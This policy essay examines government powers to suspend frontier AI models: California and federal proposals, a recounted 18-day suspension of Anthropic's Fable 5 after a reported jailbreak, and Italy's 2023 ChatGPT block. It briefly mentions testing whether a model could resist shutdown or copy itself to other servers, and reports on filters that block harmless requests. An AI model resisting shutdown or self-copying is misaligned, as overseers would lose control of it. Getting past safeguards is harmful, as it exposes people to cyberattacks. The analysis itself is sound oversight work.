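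Suspension is harder for models with published weights, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. California's report acknowledges this, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Oldham's measure excluded models whose weights anyone could freely use and modify, but required an assessment before a company published them, which is the last point at which a regulator can prevent copies from spreading.

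### Joining certification to emergency orders

Under Oldham's measure, the commission would have certified companies for one year at a time. To qualify, a company had to match the best safety practices that at least one frontier company had already implemented. A certified company could release a more capable system 14 days after notifying the commission. An uncertified company had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could then delay the release by up to 180 days.

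The commission could revoke a certificate after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, or without either in an emergency. Emergency orders also applied to certified companies, so a certificate would not have protected the large developer in the bank case.

This design gives companies a reason to seek certification, since a month's head start over a rival can be worth a lot. But it ties safety requirements to what some company already does. The commission could delay a company only if a certified competitor had shown that better practices were feasible, and it could never delay the whole industry. If every developer's model had shared the fault behind the attacks on banks, the commission could not have used an ordinary delay order against any of them and would have had to find that an emergency existed.

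The fine for defying it was also weaker than it looks. A company that expanded a system in violation of an emergency order could be fined up to 20 per cent of its Californian revenue, but only the revenue it earned during the violation. If the large developer earned all of its $2 billion a year in California, it would take in about $77 million over 14 days and pay at most $15 million. The federal bill's maximum fine for defying an emergency order, $20 million a day, would come to $280 million over the same period.

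Oldham's measure posed a greater risk to executives than to their companies. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, some executives would have been personally liable for up to $1 million for each knowing violation, and certain wilful conduct would have carried two to six years in prison.

### How quickly it takes effect, and how much it stops

Under California's recommendations, an order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court considered a challenge, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. The federal bill would require a developer to act "as soon as practicable". That wording might give a hospital an hour to move its patients' records to another system, but it also lets a reluctant developer dispute how soon it must act.

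Developers need to prepare in advance if they are to obey an immediate suspension order. According to Al Bayan, California's report recommends that developers agree on procedures with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent experts would regularly test these procedures to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The developer would be primarily responsible for containing a danger, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain it.

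An order can restrict a model without switching it off entirely. California's officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Under the federal bill, officials could first tell a developer to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability. In the bank case, the developer could cut off the agents' internet access and leave the ordinary chatbot running.

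The EU AI Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that organisations already use, so an authority can recall a model that nobody could physically return. The Act does not separately define a temporary suspension, which makes it more important for each suspension order to state when it ends.

### Expiry, review and release

Emergency orders under Oldham's measure expired after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing and issued written findings. The commission could then extend an order for up to 60 days. The measure did not specify whether the commission could extend an order again, which a better draft would make clear. A 60-day extension of a full shutdown could cost the large developer about $330 million in sales.

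An expiry date makes the authority prove that the danger continues. Without one, the developer has to prove that the danger has passed, which is difficult if officials keep asking for more tests.

The measure also entitled anyone challenging an order to a first court hearing within 72 hours of filing. A challenger could argue that the evidence was insufficient, or that the order was broader than necessary or unconstitutional. "Affected parties" could ask for review, and these might include a start-up whose hiring tool stops working when a large developer's model goes offline. The start-up may be better placed than the developer to explain why a narrower order would be enough.

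California's report recommends lifting an order once the imminent danger has passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

It is harder to decide that the danger has passed with an AI model than with most physical products. In China's power-bank recalls, a manufacturer could remove the danger by using sound battery cells, but nobody can open a model and replace the part that makes it attack banks. A suspension order should therefore specify what evidence would end it, such as 3,000 varied and realistic simulations of the agents' work without a single break-in.

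### A rule for deciding

An official can compare the harm that a suspension would probably prevent with the cost to users. A simple rule is to suspend if:

*q* × *h* × *e* × *d* > *b* × *d* + *s*

Here *q* is the chance that the danger is real, *h* is the daily harm if it is, and *e* is the share of that harm a suspension would prevent. The suspension lasts *d* days. Users lose a benefit of *b* on each of those days, plus a one-off loss of *s* from switching to another system.

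For the bank case, suppose for illustration that *h* is $500 million, *d* is 18 days, *b* is $20 million and *s* is $30 million. The suspension costs users 18 × $20 million + $30 million, or $390 million. If *e* is 0.6 and the danger is real, the suspension averts 18 × $500 million × 0.6, or $5.4 billion, in harm. Dividing $390 million by $5.4 billion gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, so officials should suspend the model if they think the chance that the danger is real is higher than that.

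If the attackers can easily move to a similar model, *e* might be only 0.05. The suspension then averts at most $450 million, and the threshold rises to 87 per cent. Officials should therefore first find out whether the same agents could run on a rival's model the next day. If so, it may be better to act against several developers at once or to help the banks block the attacks.

When a system has few substitutes, requiring the danger to be more likely than not would be much too strict. If officials put *q* at 20 per cent, a suspension would avert an expected $1.08 billion of harm for $390 million, but a 50 per cent standard would forbid it. However, officials who suspended systems whenever *q* was just above 7 per cent would be wrong about 13 times out of 14, and the public might stop tolerating the power long before it averted a disaster.

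Officials can reduce the cost of a mistaken suspension by checking early. Suppose three days of tests can establish whether the danger is real, and officials end the suspension at once if it is not. A false alarm then costs users $90 million instead of $390 million, and the threshold falls from 7 to about 2 per cent. With easy substitutes, it falls from 87 to 60 per cent. This is a good reason to require a review within days, even when the authority can suspend for longer.

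A narrower order can also be the better choice. Suppose that cutting off the agents' internet access would avert half the harm and cost users $4 million a day plus $5 million to adjust, or $77 million over 18 days. With these figures, the narrower order is better than a full suspension as long as *q* is below about 35 per cent. Above that, the additional harm that a full suspension averts is worth the additional cost.

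The calculation's accuracy depends on the estimates, and officials who expect blame for a disaster may exaggerate *q* or *h*. The calculation also doesn't specify how to put a dollar value on deaths or how to treat irreversible harm. Its main use is to make officials write down assumptions that a court can then question.

### Due process, political misuse and delay

One objection to immediate orders is that they punish a developer before it has had a hearing. Suspending sales for 72 hours before the first hearing would cost the large developer about $16 million, while delaying the order until the hearing could allow the attacks to cause another $1.5 billion of damage. That difference justifies acting first when the evidence is good and the hearing follows within days. The order would still be unfair to a developer that turns out to be innocent. The state could compensate that developer, but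 officials might then act too late if the money had to come from their own budget.

Political misuse is harder to rule out. The US government and California disagree sharply about AI, and a president or governor could be tempted to suspend the model of a company that had supported an opponent. Oldham's measure guarded against this by limiting the governor's power to remove commissioners, restricting the shares commissioners could hold in frontier companies, and barring them from working for such companies for five years after they left. It also required objective indicators of catastrophic harm, which would have helped a court to recognise a pretext.

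An official can misuse the suspension power without giving an order. A private hint of suspension might make a company change its product or public statements, and a court cannot review a hint that nobody reports. Precise legal triggers for suspension make such threats less credible. A law could also require officials to publish their orders and record their contacts with developers.

Critics can also argue that any order will come too late, because agents can cause enormous damage in the hours officials spend gathering evidence and taking advice. The developer's duty to act first and the preparations for a shutdown reduce this risk, but officials still have to find out about the danger. The federal bill would give developers 15 days to report an incident. At $500 million a day, the damage could reach $7.5 billion before the report was due. According to Al Bayan, California's report recommends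 a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. That would reduce the figure to $500 million.

A suspension power could make developers slower to report, since an honest report may lead to a halt in their sales. Officials therefore need other sources of information. California's report recommends extending the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. An engineer who had left the large developer could then warn the state about the attacks without waiting for the company to decide that it was at fault.

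## Carrying out a suspension and restoring access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. The controls lasted 18 days.

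### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public, with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models |
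| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again |

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times). *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence "until further notice"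 and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well. Its other models stayed available.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline on 24 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some websites wrongly reported that Fable 5 returned on 18 June, the day four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick about its "continued unavailability" (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026)).

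### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that users could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking, and get help finding weaknesses in software. Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials on the day of the order, according to The Irish Times.

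David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller version of the government's case, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He considered the bypass serious enough to make the model work as a cyberweapon. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

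Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. The government does not appear to have published the evaluation.

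Anthropic replied on 12 June that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known weaknesses. Eighteen days later, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, some much less capable, and reported that all eight could do it.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, gives the result a little outside support by quoting a security researcher who had read the findings and thought they showed ordinary defensive work.

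But the comparison covers only the weaknesses in Amazon's report, so it does not show whether someone could have extended the same method to more dangerous requests. Anthropic says its filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass worked only on requests within that margin. It also says nobody had found a way to broadly unlock the model's dangerous abilities. An official who doubted either statement had some reason to worry, even if the reported examples were trivial.

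The order divided people who usually agree about regulation. An AFP report in Japan Today lists Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen among the order's defenders. Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser, accused such defenders of intellectual dishonesty because they had attacked the previous administration's attempts at regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, objected to making such a decision impulsively. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks and that rival models probably had similar abilities. She also considered export controls the wrong tool, because they cut off allies who needed the models for cyberdefence.

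Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties two days before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process.

### Why the order mentioned nationality

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, without a public rulemaking, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item.

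US law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not the model itself. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau took the view that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might defend its new position. The government could argue that access may transfer the technology, because a rival could ask the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The weakness of this argument is that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

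The choice of law also explains why the order fit the danger so poorly. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The order did not cover American criminals, for whom a jailbreak works equally well, but the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, lost access.

### Voluntary review before release

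Ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed a much gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Under the framework, agencies run classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings.

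The executive order states that one of its sections does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section and left the department's powers under other laws intact, and Lutnick used one of those powers.

The framework was not due until August, but the government had already tested Fable 5. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch days before its release. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. The reported approval had no legal force, since no law required Anthropic to get it. Officials could still act on later evidence, because any test can miss something. But the department should have explained what Amazon had found that its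 own testers had not.

The suspension made the voluntary framework harder to refuse. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June, following a request from the administration, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. But Fable 5 was suspended even though Anthropic had submitted it for testing, so cooperation does not guarantee that a developer will avoid suspension.

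### What changed before the models came back

Most of the public information about the repairs comes from Anthropic. Axios reported on 27 June that it was unclear exactly how the company had addressed the government's concerns (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| A new filter blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases | Anthropic |
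| The new filter also blocks more harmless requests | Anthropic |
| CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, describing CAISI's view |
| Anthropic will work with the government on standards and releases | Anthropic, and Lutnick in his letter of 26 June |
| Safeguards are adequate for selected users of Mythos 5 | Lutnick in the same letter |

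The new filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers during a conversation. If it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

A block rate of 99 per cent is less reassuring against a persistent attacker, who can keep trying. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, an occasional success matters little, but that judgement is Anthropic's too. The 99 per cent figure covers only the method in Amazon's report.

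A filter that blocks harmless requests disrupts legitimate work, which is easy to overlook. If customers send 10 million harmless coding requests a day and the new filter blocks an extra 0.5 per cent of them (illustrative figures), that adds 50,000 interruptions a day, some of them to people trying to repair insecure software.

Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with government testers, supply computing power for their research and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Some of this continues nearly two years of cooperation. The commitments are voluntary, and they could not have made the June version of Fable 5 safer.

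If Anthropic's account is correct, the department's own testers at CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards on the product the department had suspended. They may have formed that view only after the order, or Lutnick may have given more weight to other evidence. A published test report would have settled these questions.

### Notice, scope and fallback models

An authority should send its notice to a developer contact that is staffed at all hours. The notice should name the affected versions, state what the developer must disable and by when, and identify an official who can answer technical questions immediately. It should also describe the evidence. In June, Anthropic had to work out from a verbal account which report had caused the order. Details that would help attackers can go in a confidential annex, so the developer can reproduce the fault without the method becoming public.

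The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the formal order. An authority should usually offer that chance, even if it lasts only a few hours. Sacks's account suggests that officials did ask, but without a written request outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic refused to do.

The authority should also check that the developer can carry out the order as written. If officials had asked Anthropic how it would identify foreign nationals, they would have learned that banning those users meant shutting off access for everyone. They could then have compared a complete shutdown with other measures, such as blocking all cybersecurity requests or limiting the model to existing business customers. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. That might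 make a similar order narrower in future, but millions of harmless users would have to hand over sensitive information.

Customers need another model to switch to. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their contracts, data rules and validation procedures allowed a substitute before rerouting work to it. For example, the refund agent's certificate ends when the start-up changes the model, so a sudden switch would leave the phone company with an uncertified agent. The start-up could pay to test a fallback model in advance. Repeating the conversations and the attacks cost $12,650 in the earlier example. Without such tests, the agent could still use the fallback model to answer questions while human staff approved the refunds.

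A suspension can easily miss cloud resellers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Anthropic's models. Other companies also build those models into their own products. Greenberg Traurig warned that a provider might keep sending requests to a suspended model through a managed service or a secondary platform, and that some software automatically adopts the newest model. A developer should therefore keep a current list of resellers and model names, send every reseller the same instruction, and use test requests to confirm that the model no longer responds. Customers should record when they stopped using the model and what replaced it.

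Some customers cannot safely stop using an AI system at once. A security team might be halfway through repairing a power company's software, for example, or a hospital might depend on a product without knowing which model it uses. Authorities and developers should agree in advance which users can keep restricted access, and under what supervision. Deciding this during an emergency favours organisations that know whom to call. Legion LegalTech, a small American company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, lacked such access and sued the government on 23 June, claiming that the order threatened its existence.

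### Evidence for restoration and a staged return

Lutnick explained in his first letter how to apply for a licence, but the published accounts don't mention a test for ending the restrictions. The members of Congress asked what criteria the department would use, how long a decision would take and who would make it.

If a system is suspended because a safeguard was bypassed, the authority could set the test for restoring access on the first day. The developer would have to show that the reported method no longer worked, that close variations also failed, and that the repair had not created another way around the safeguard. Independent testers would need access to the repaired version. For example, they might try 3,000 variations, spend 200 hours looking for new methods, and send 10,000 ordinary coding requests to count how many the safeguard wrongly blocks. They should also run the dangerous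 task on models that remain on sale, because keeping one product off the market achieves little if the others do equally well.

The June restoration happened in stages. On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Bove, more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Fable 5 returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, but customers of the three cloud companies waited longer.

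Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first made sense because its approved users were organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and they had the most to lose from going without it. A small group is also easier to monitor. A developer could use the first stage to watch for new bypasses, then open the model to more customers every few days if it found none. Officials should write down what would make them stop or reverse the process, such as a confirmed bypass that works for a whole class of dangerous requests.

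### Models with published weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone only because it had not published the weights. Nobody can practically contain the global distribution of published weights, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

The repair that ended the June suspension would not have worked for a model with published weights either. It relied on a classifier, which is separate from the model it protects, so anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave the classifier out. A developer can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but others can retrain it to comply. The developer could also publish a safer version, which careful users would install, but an attacker would keep the old one.

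Export law is also weakest here. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of controlled technology, but US export rules exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. According to Harvard Law Review's analysis, even Anthropic might plausibly have claimed that exemption for Fable 5.

An order can still apply to companies. With suitable legislation, an authority could tell the developer to remove its download page, stop selling access and hold back its next version. It could order platforms within its territory to delete their copies, and cloud companies to stop offering the model as a ready-made service. It could also forbid regulated businesses, such as banks, to use the model for certain tasks.

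If ten hosting companies handled 90 per cent of a published model's use, ordering them to suspend it would stop most accidental harm, because few ordinary businesses would go to the trouble of running the model themselves. The orders would stop far less than 90 per cent of deliberate attacks, since attackers have the strongest reason to keep a private copy. To counter these attacks, officials would do better to warn likely victims and help them repair their systems. The June executive order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs.

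Published weights also make suspending a closed model less effective. Kimi K2.7, one of the eight models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit in Anthropic's tests, has published weights. If Anthropic's results are right, an attacker could have obtained the same help from Kimi K2.7 throughout the 18 days.

### Trigger, proof, scope and review

The June order's trigger was weak. Lutnick's stated purpose was to prevent use by foreign military intelligence, but the public argument was about a bypass available to anyone. A law written for emergency suspensions might not have covered the case either. Fable 5 had only answered requests it should have refused, which does not clearly match any of the triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act. California's proposed standard, an imminent threat of catastrophic harm, might fit Sacks's description of the danger but not Anthropic's.

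Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun to draft a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A law could allow a full suspension only if the first two scores were high. Someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring, because developers have an incentive to understate their own faults.

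The government may have had good classified evidence, but the public record does not contain enough evidence to justify an 18-day suspension. The most useful evidence would have been a comparison with other models, which testers could have completed within days. Anthropic has published such a comparison, and the government has not. This supports Anthropic's account but does not prove it, because the company chose the tests.

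The order was too broad because it cut off hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, over a fault in how one model handled cybersecurity requests. It was also too narrow because it left rival products with reportedly similar abilities on sale. A better-targeted order might have required Anthropic to block the affected requests in Fable 5 while the department tested comparable models from every developer.

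The greatest failing was the lack of formal review. Kessler confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order and said that none had to. The order also had no expiry date. Under Oldham's proposed California measure, it would have ended on 26 June unless the authority had held a hearing and issued written findings. Legion would also have had a first court hearing by that day. Instead, access to the models resumed after private talks between Anthropic's executives and senior officials. People familiar with the talks said that Amodei's low profile in them had reduced friction.

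The return of a suspended product should not depend on how well the company's chief executive gets on with the government. Anthropic was already in court over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that a federal judge struck down one version of that label in August, partly on free-speech grounds, and that an appeals court upheld another in September. Neither ruling concerned the June order, and the administration said the matters were unrelated. That may be true, but outsiders could not check because the letter gave no explanation.

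A three-day suspension would have been much easier to defend. Officials had a report from a credible company about a product three days old, and they could have used the time to test the product against its rivals. They should then have had to publish a finding, narrow the order or let it lapse. Even the partial clearance on 26 June gave customers little security, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

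## Measuring what suspensions achieve and cost

Fable 5's suspension lasted 18 days, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of the harm it prevented or the losses it caused users. Without such estimates, the next official who considers a suspension will have to guess most of the figures in the decision rule described earlier. An evaluation of a suspension should cover five effects.

| Effect | Where to look | Main difficulty |
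|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | Incidents before, during and after the suspension | Nobody sees what would have happened without the order |
| Repairs made | Tests of the old and the repaired version | The developer might have made the repairs anyway |
| Users' losses | Output of affected users and of similar users elsewhere | A few users may lose far more than the average |
| Movement to substitutes | Use of rival products and of tools for getting round a block | Some users hide what they do |
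| Lasting effect on the supplier | Renewals, revenue and share prices | The fault itself also drives customers away |

Harm averted is the hardest to measure, though it can be roughly estimated when the harm is frequent. Suppose the refund agent handles 600,000 conversations in 18 days and pays 3 wrong refunds per 1,000. Suspending it for that time prevents about 1,800 wrong refunds. If the human staff who replace it pay 1 wrong refund per 1,000 conversations, the suspension prevents about 1,200 overall.

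This method does not work for rare disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of enabling a serious attack in any 18-day period. If officials suspend it for that long and no attack follows, they have learned almost nothing, because 99 times out of 100 there would have been no attack anyway. A hundred such suspensions would avert one attack on average, and nobody could tell which suspension had averted it. Officials can therefore judge a suspension order only by the evidence behind it, such as tests of what the model could do and whether rival models could do the same.

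### The ChatGPT block in Italy

The best evidence on the downsides of suspensions comes from Italy. On 30 March 2023 the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI had already repaired the fault, so the order could not have prevented that leak. But the Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.

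The order restricted data processing, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because it cut off one group of people while similar people elsewhere kept access. The block came without warning, so Italians had no time to prepare. The Garante acted over privacy, not because of anything happening in the Italian economy, so some other change is less likely to explain a difference between Italy and its neighbours.

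Researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if output falls by 8 per cent in Italy and by 2 per cent in France over the same weeks, they attribute the difference of 6 percentage points to the block. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend.

### Programmers' output

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France using public records of their daily activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile became about 50 per cent less likely to publish a new software release.

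That figure reflects a small absolute change. On a typical day, about 24 in 1,000 of these users published a release, and the block reduced this by about 12. Their other activity did not change significantly, nor did the output of users who listed no organisation. The researchers found no effect after the second day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this draft a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it began. This time they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' code, but Italians did resolve fewer of the bugs and requests listed for their projects.

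Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave wrong answers to programming questions, which beginners struggled to spot. The rise in output is only weakly significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, but the rise in accepted changes remains significant.

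Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT to four weeks after it. Italians' productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to add code to a project, fell by 6.4 per cent during the block, with a likely range of about 2 to 10 per cent. Less experienced programmers benefited most from ChatGPT.

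Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show how a loss of access affects software projects. But they also found a fall of 8.7 per cent in the first week, so the length of the study cannot fully explain the conflict between the results. The two teams chose different users, comparison countries and measures of output, and it is unclear which difference matters most. For a suspension that lasts weeks, 6.4 per cent is the more relevant estimate. Until the conflict is explained, neither study is a sound basis for claiming that beginners in particular gain or lose from a suspension.

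Programmers do not seem to have fully made up the lost work after the block. To catch up within four weeks, they would have had to raise their output 6 or 7 per cent above normal. Their output was close to normal, and the margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 5 per cent. However, they started about 10 per cent more new projects after ChatGPT returned, so they may have postponed starting some projects during the block.

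All these figures are averages that include people who had never used ChatGPT. If 30 per cent of Italian programmers used it (an illustrative figure), an average fall of 6.4 per cent means that those users lost an average of about 21 per cent of their output. Programmers would probably lose more today, since they give AI systems far larger tasks than they did in 2023.

An official who applied the programmers' average loss to every customer would also badly underestimate the losses of users who cannot work at all during a suspension. A company with ten programmers who each cost it $8,000 a month would lose about $5,000 from a 6.4 per cent fall in output over a month. The start-up with $2 million in yearly revenue would lose nearly $100,000 in sales if its hiring tool stopped for 18 days because the underlying model was offline.

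### Analysts and share prices

Financial analysts forecast companies' profits, and investors rely on these forecasts when they trade. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, using a sample of 177 analysts and 112 companies. The comparison is good because news about a company reaches both groups. During the block, analysts in Italy became 10.9 per cent less likely to issue a forecast for a company in a given month.

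Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues later checked the analysts' reports with software that detects AI-written text. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block, which supports the view that the loss of ChatGPT caused the change. The analysts' forecasts also became less accurate. Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share, widened for Italian companies. Wider spreads make trading more expensive, so suspending a product can impose costs even on investors who have never used it.

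The earlier version reports a much larger and less convincing result. It matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Italian companies in the sectors where ChatGPT could do the most work, such as information and professional services, lost about 9 per cent of their value relative to less exposed ones over the four weeks. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly.

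The work that companies lost in four weeks is too little to explain a 9 per cent fall in their value. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit (an illustrative figure), 9 per cent of its value equals about 16 months of profit. Most people also expected ChatGPT to return. Investors may have feared that Italy would regulate AI strictly for years. Bertomeu and colleagues offer some support for this, since the exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after access returned. But the calculation weights large companies more heavily, so bad news at a few of them could also have caused much of the fall. The abstract of the 2025 version does not mention the result.

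If investors did react to the risk of future regulation, even a short suspension can have a lasting cost. An authority could reduce that cost by publishing its reasons and its conditions for lifting the suspension, so investors do not have to guess what else it might do.

### Getting round the block

OpenAI identified Italian users by their internet addresses, so they could avoid the block quite easily with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 index of search interest on the first working day of the block, and were about 21 points higher on average that week.

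Searches for VPNs don't show how many people used one, so the study also measured use of Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Italian use of Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to block, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so people at large companies probably found it harder to get round the block than freelancers did.

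Circumvention reduces both the disruption a suspension causes and the protection it provides. Somebody who reached ChatGPT through a VPN lost little working time, so the studies probably underestimate how much a complete cutoff would disrupt work. But that person also kept sending personal data to OpenAI, which the Garante wanted to prevent, so an evaluation that counts only blocked accounts would overstate the protection.

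Programmers also had legal substitutes. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Bard did not launch in Europe until July. A suspension harms users much less when they can easily switch to a good substitute.

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide, so a VPN would not have helped anyone reach it. Customers had to switch to another model from Anthropic or a rival. Cloud companies that sell several developers' models could measure this switching by comparing each model's daily use before and after 12 June, and could see how many customers came back in July. An authority needs these figures to estimate how much harm it averted.

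### What OpenAI changed

The Garante set out its conditions for ChatGPT's return twelve days after the order. Under Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the main ones:

- explain on its website how it used personal data, and show Italian users this notice before they signed up;
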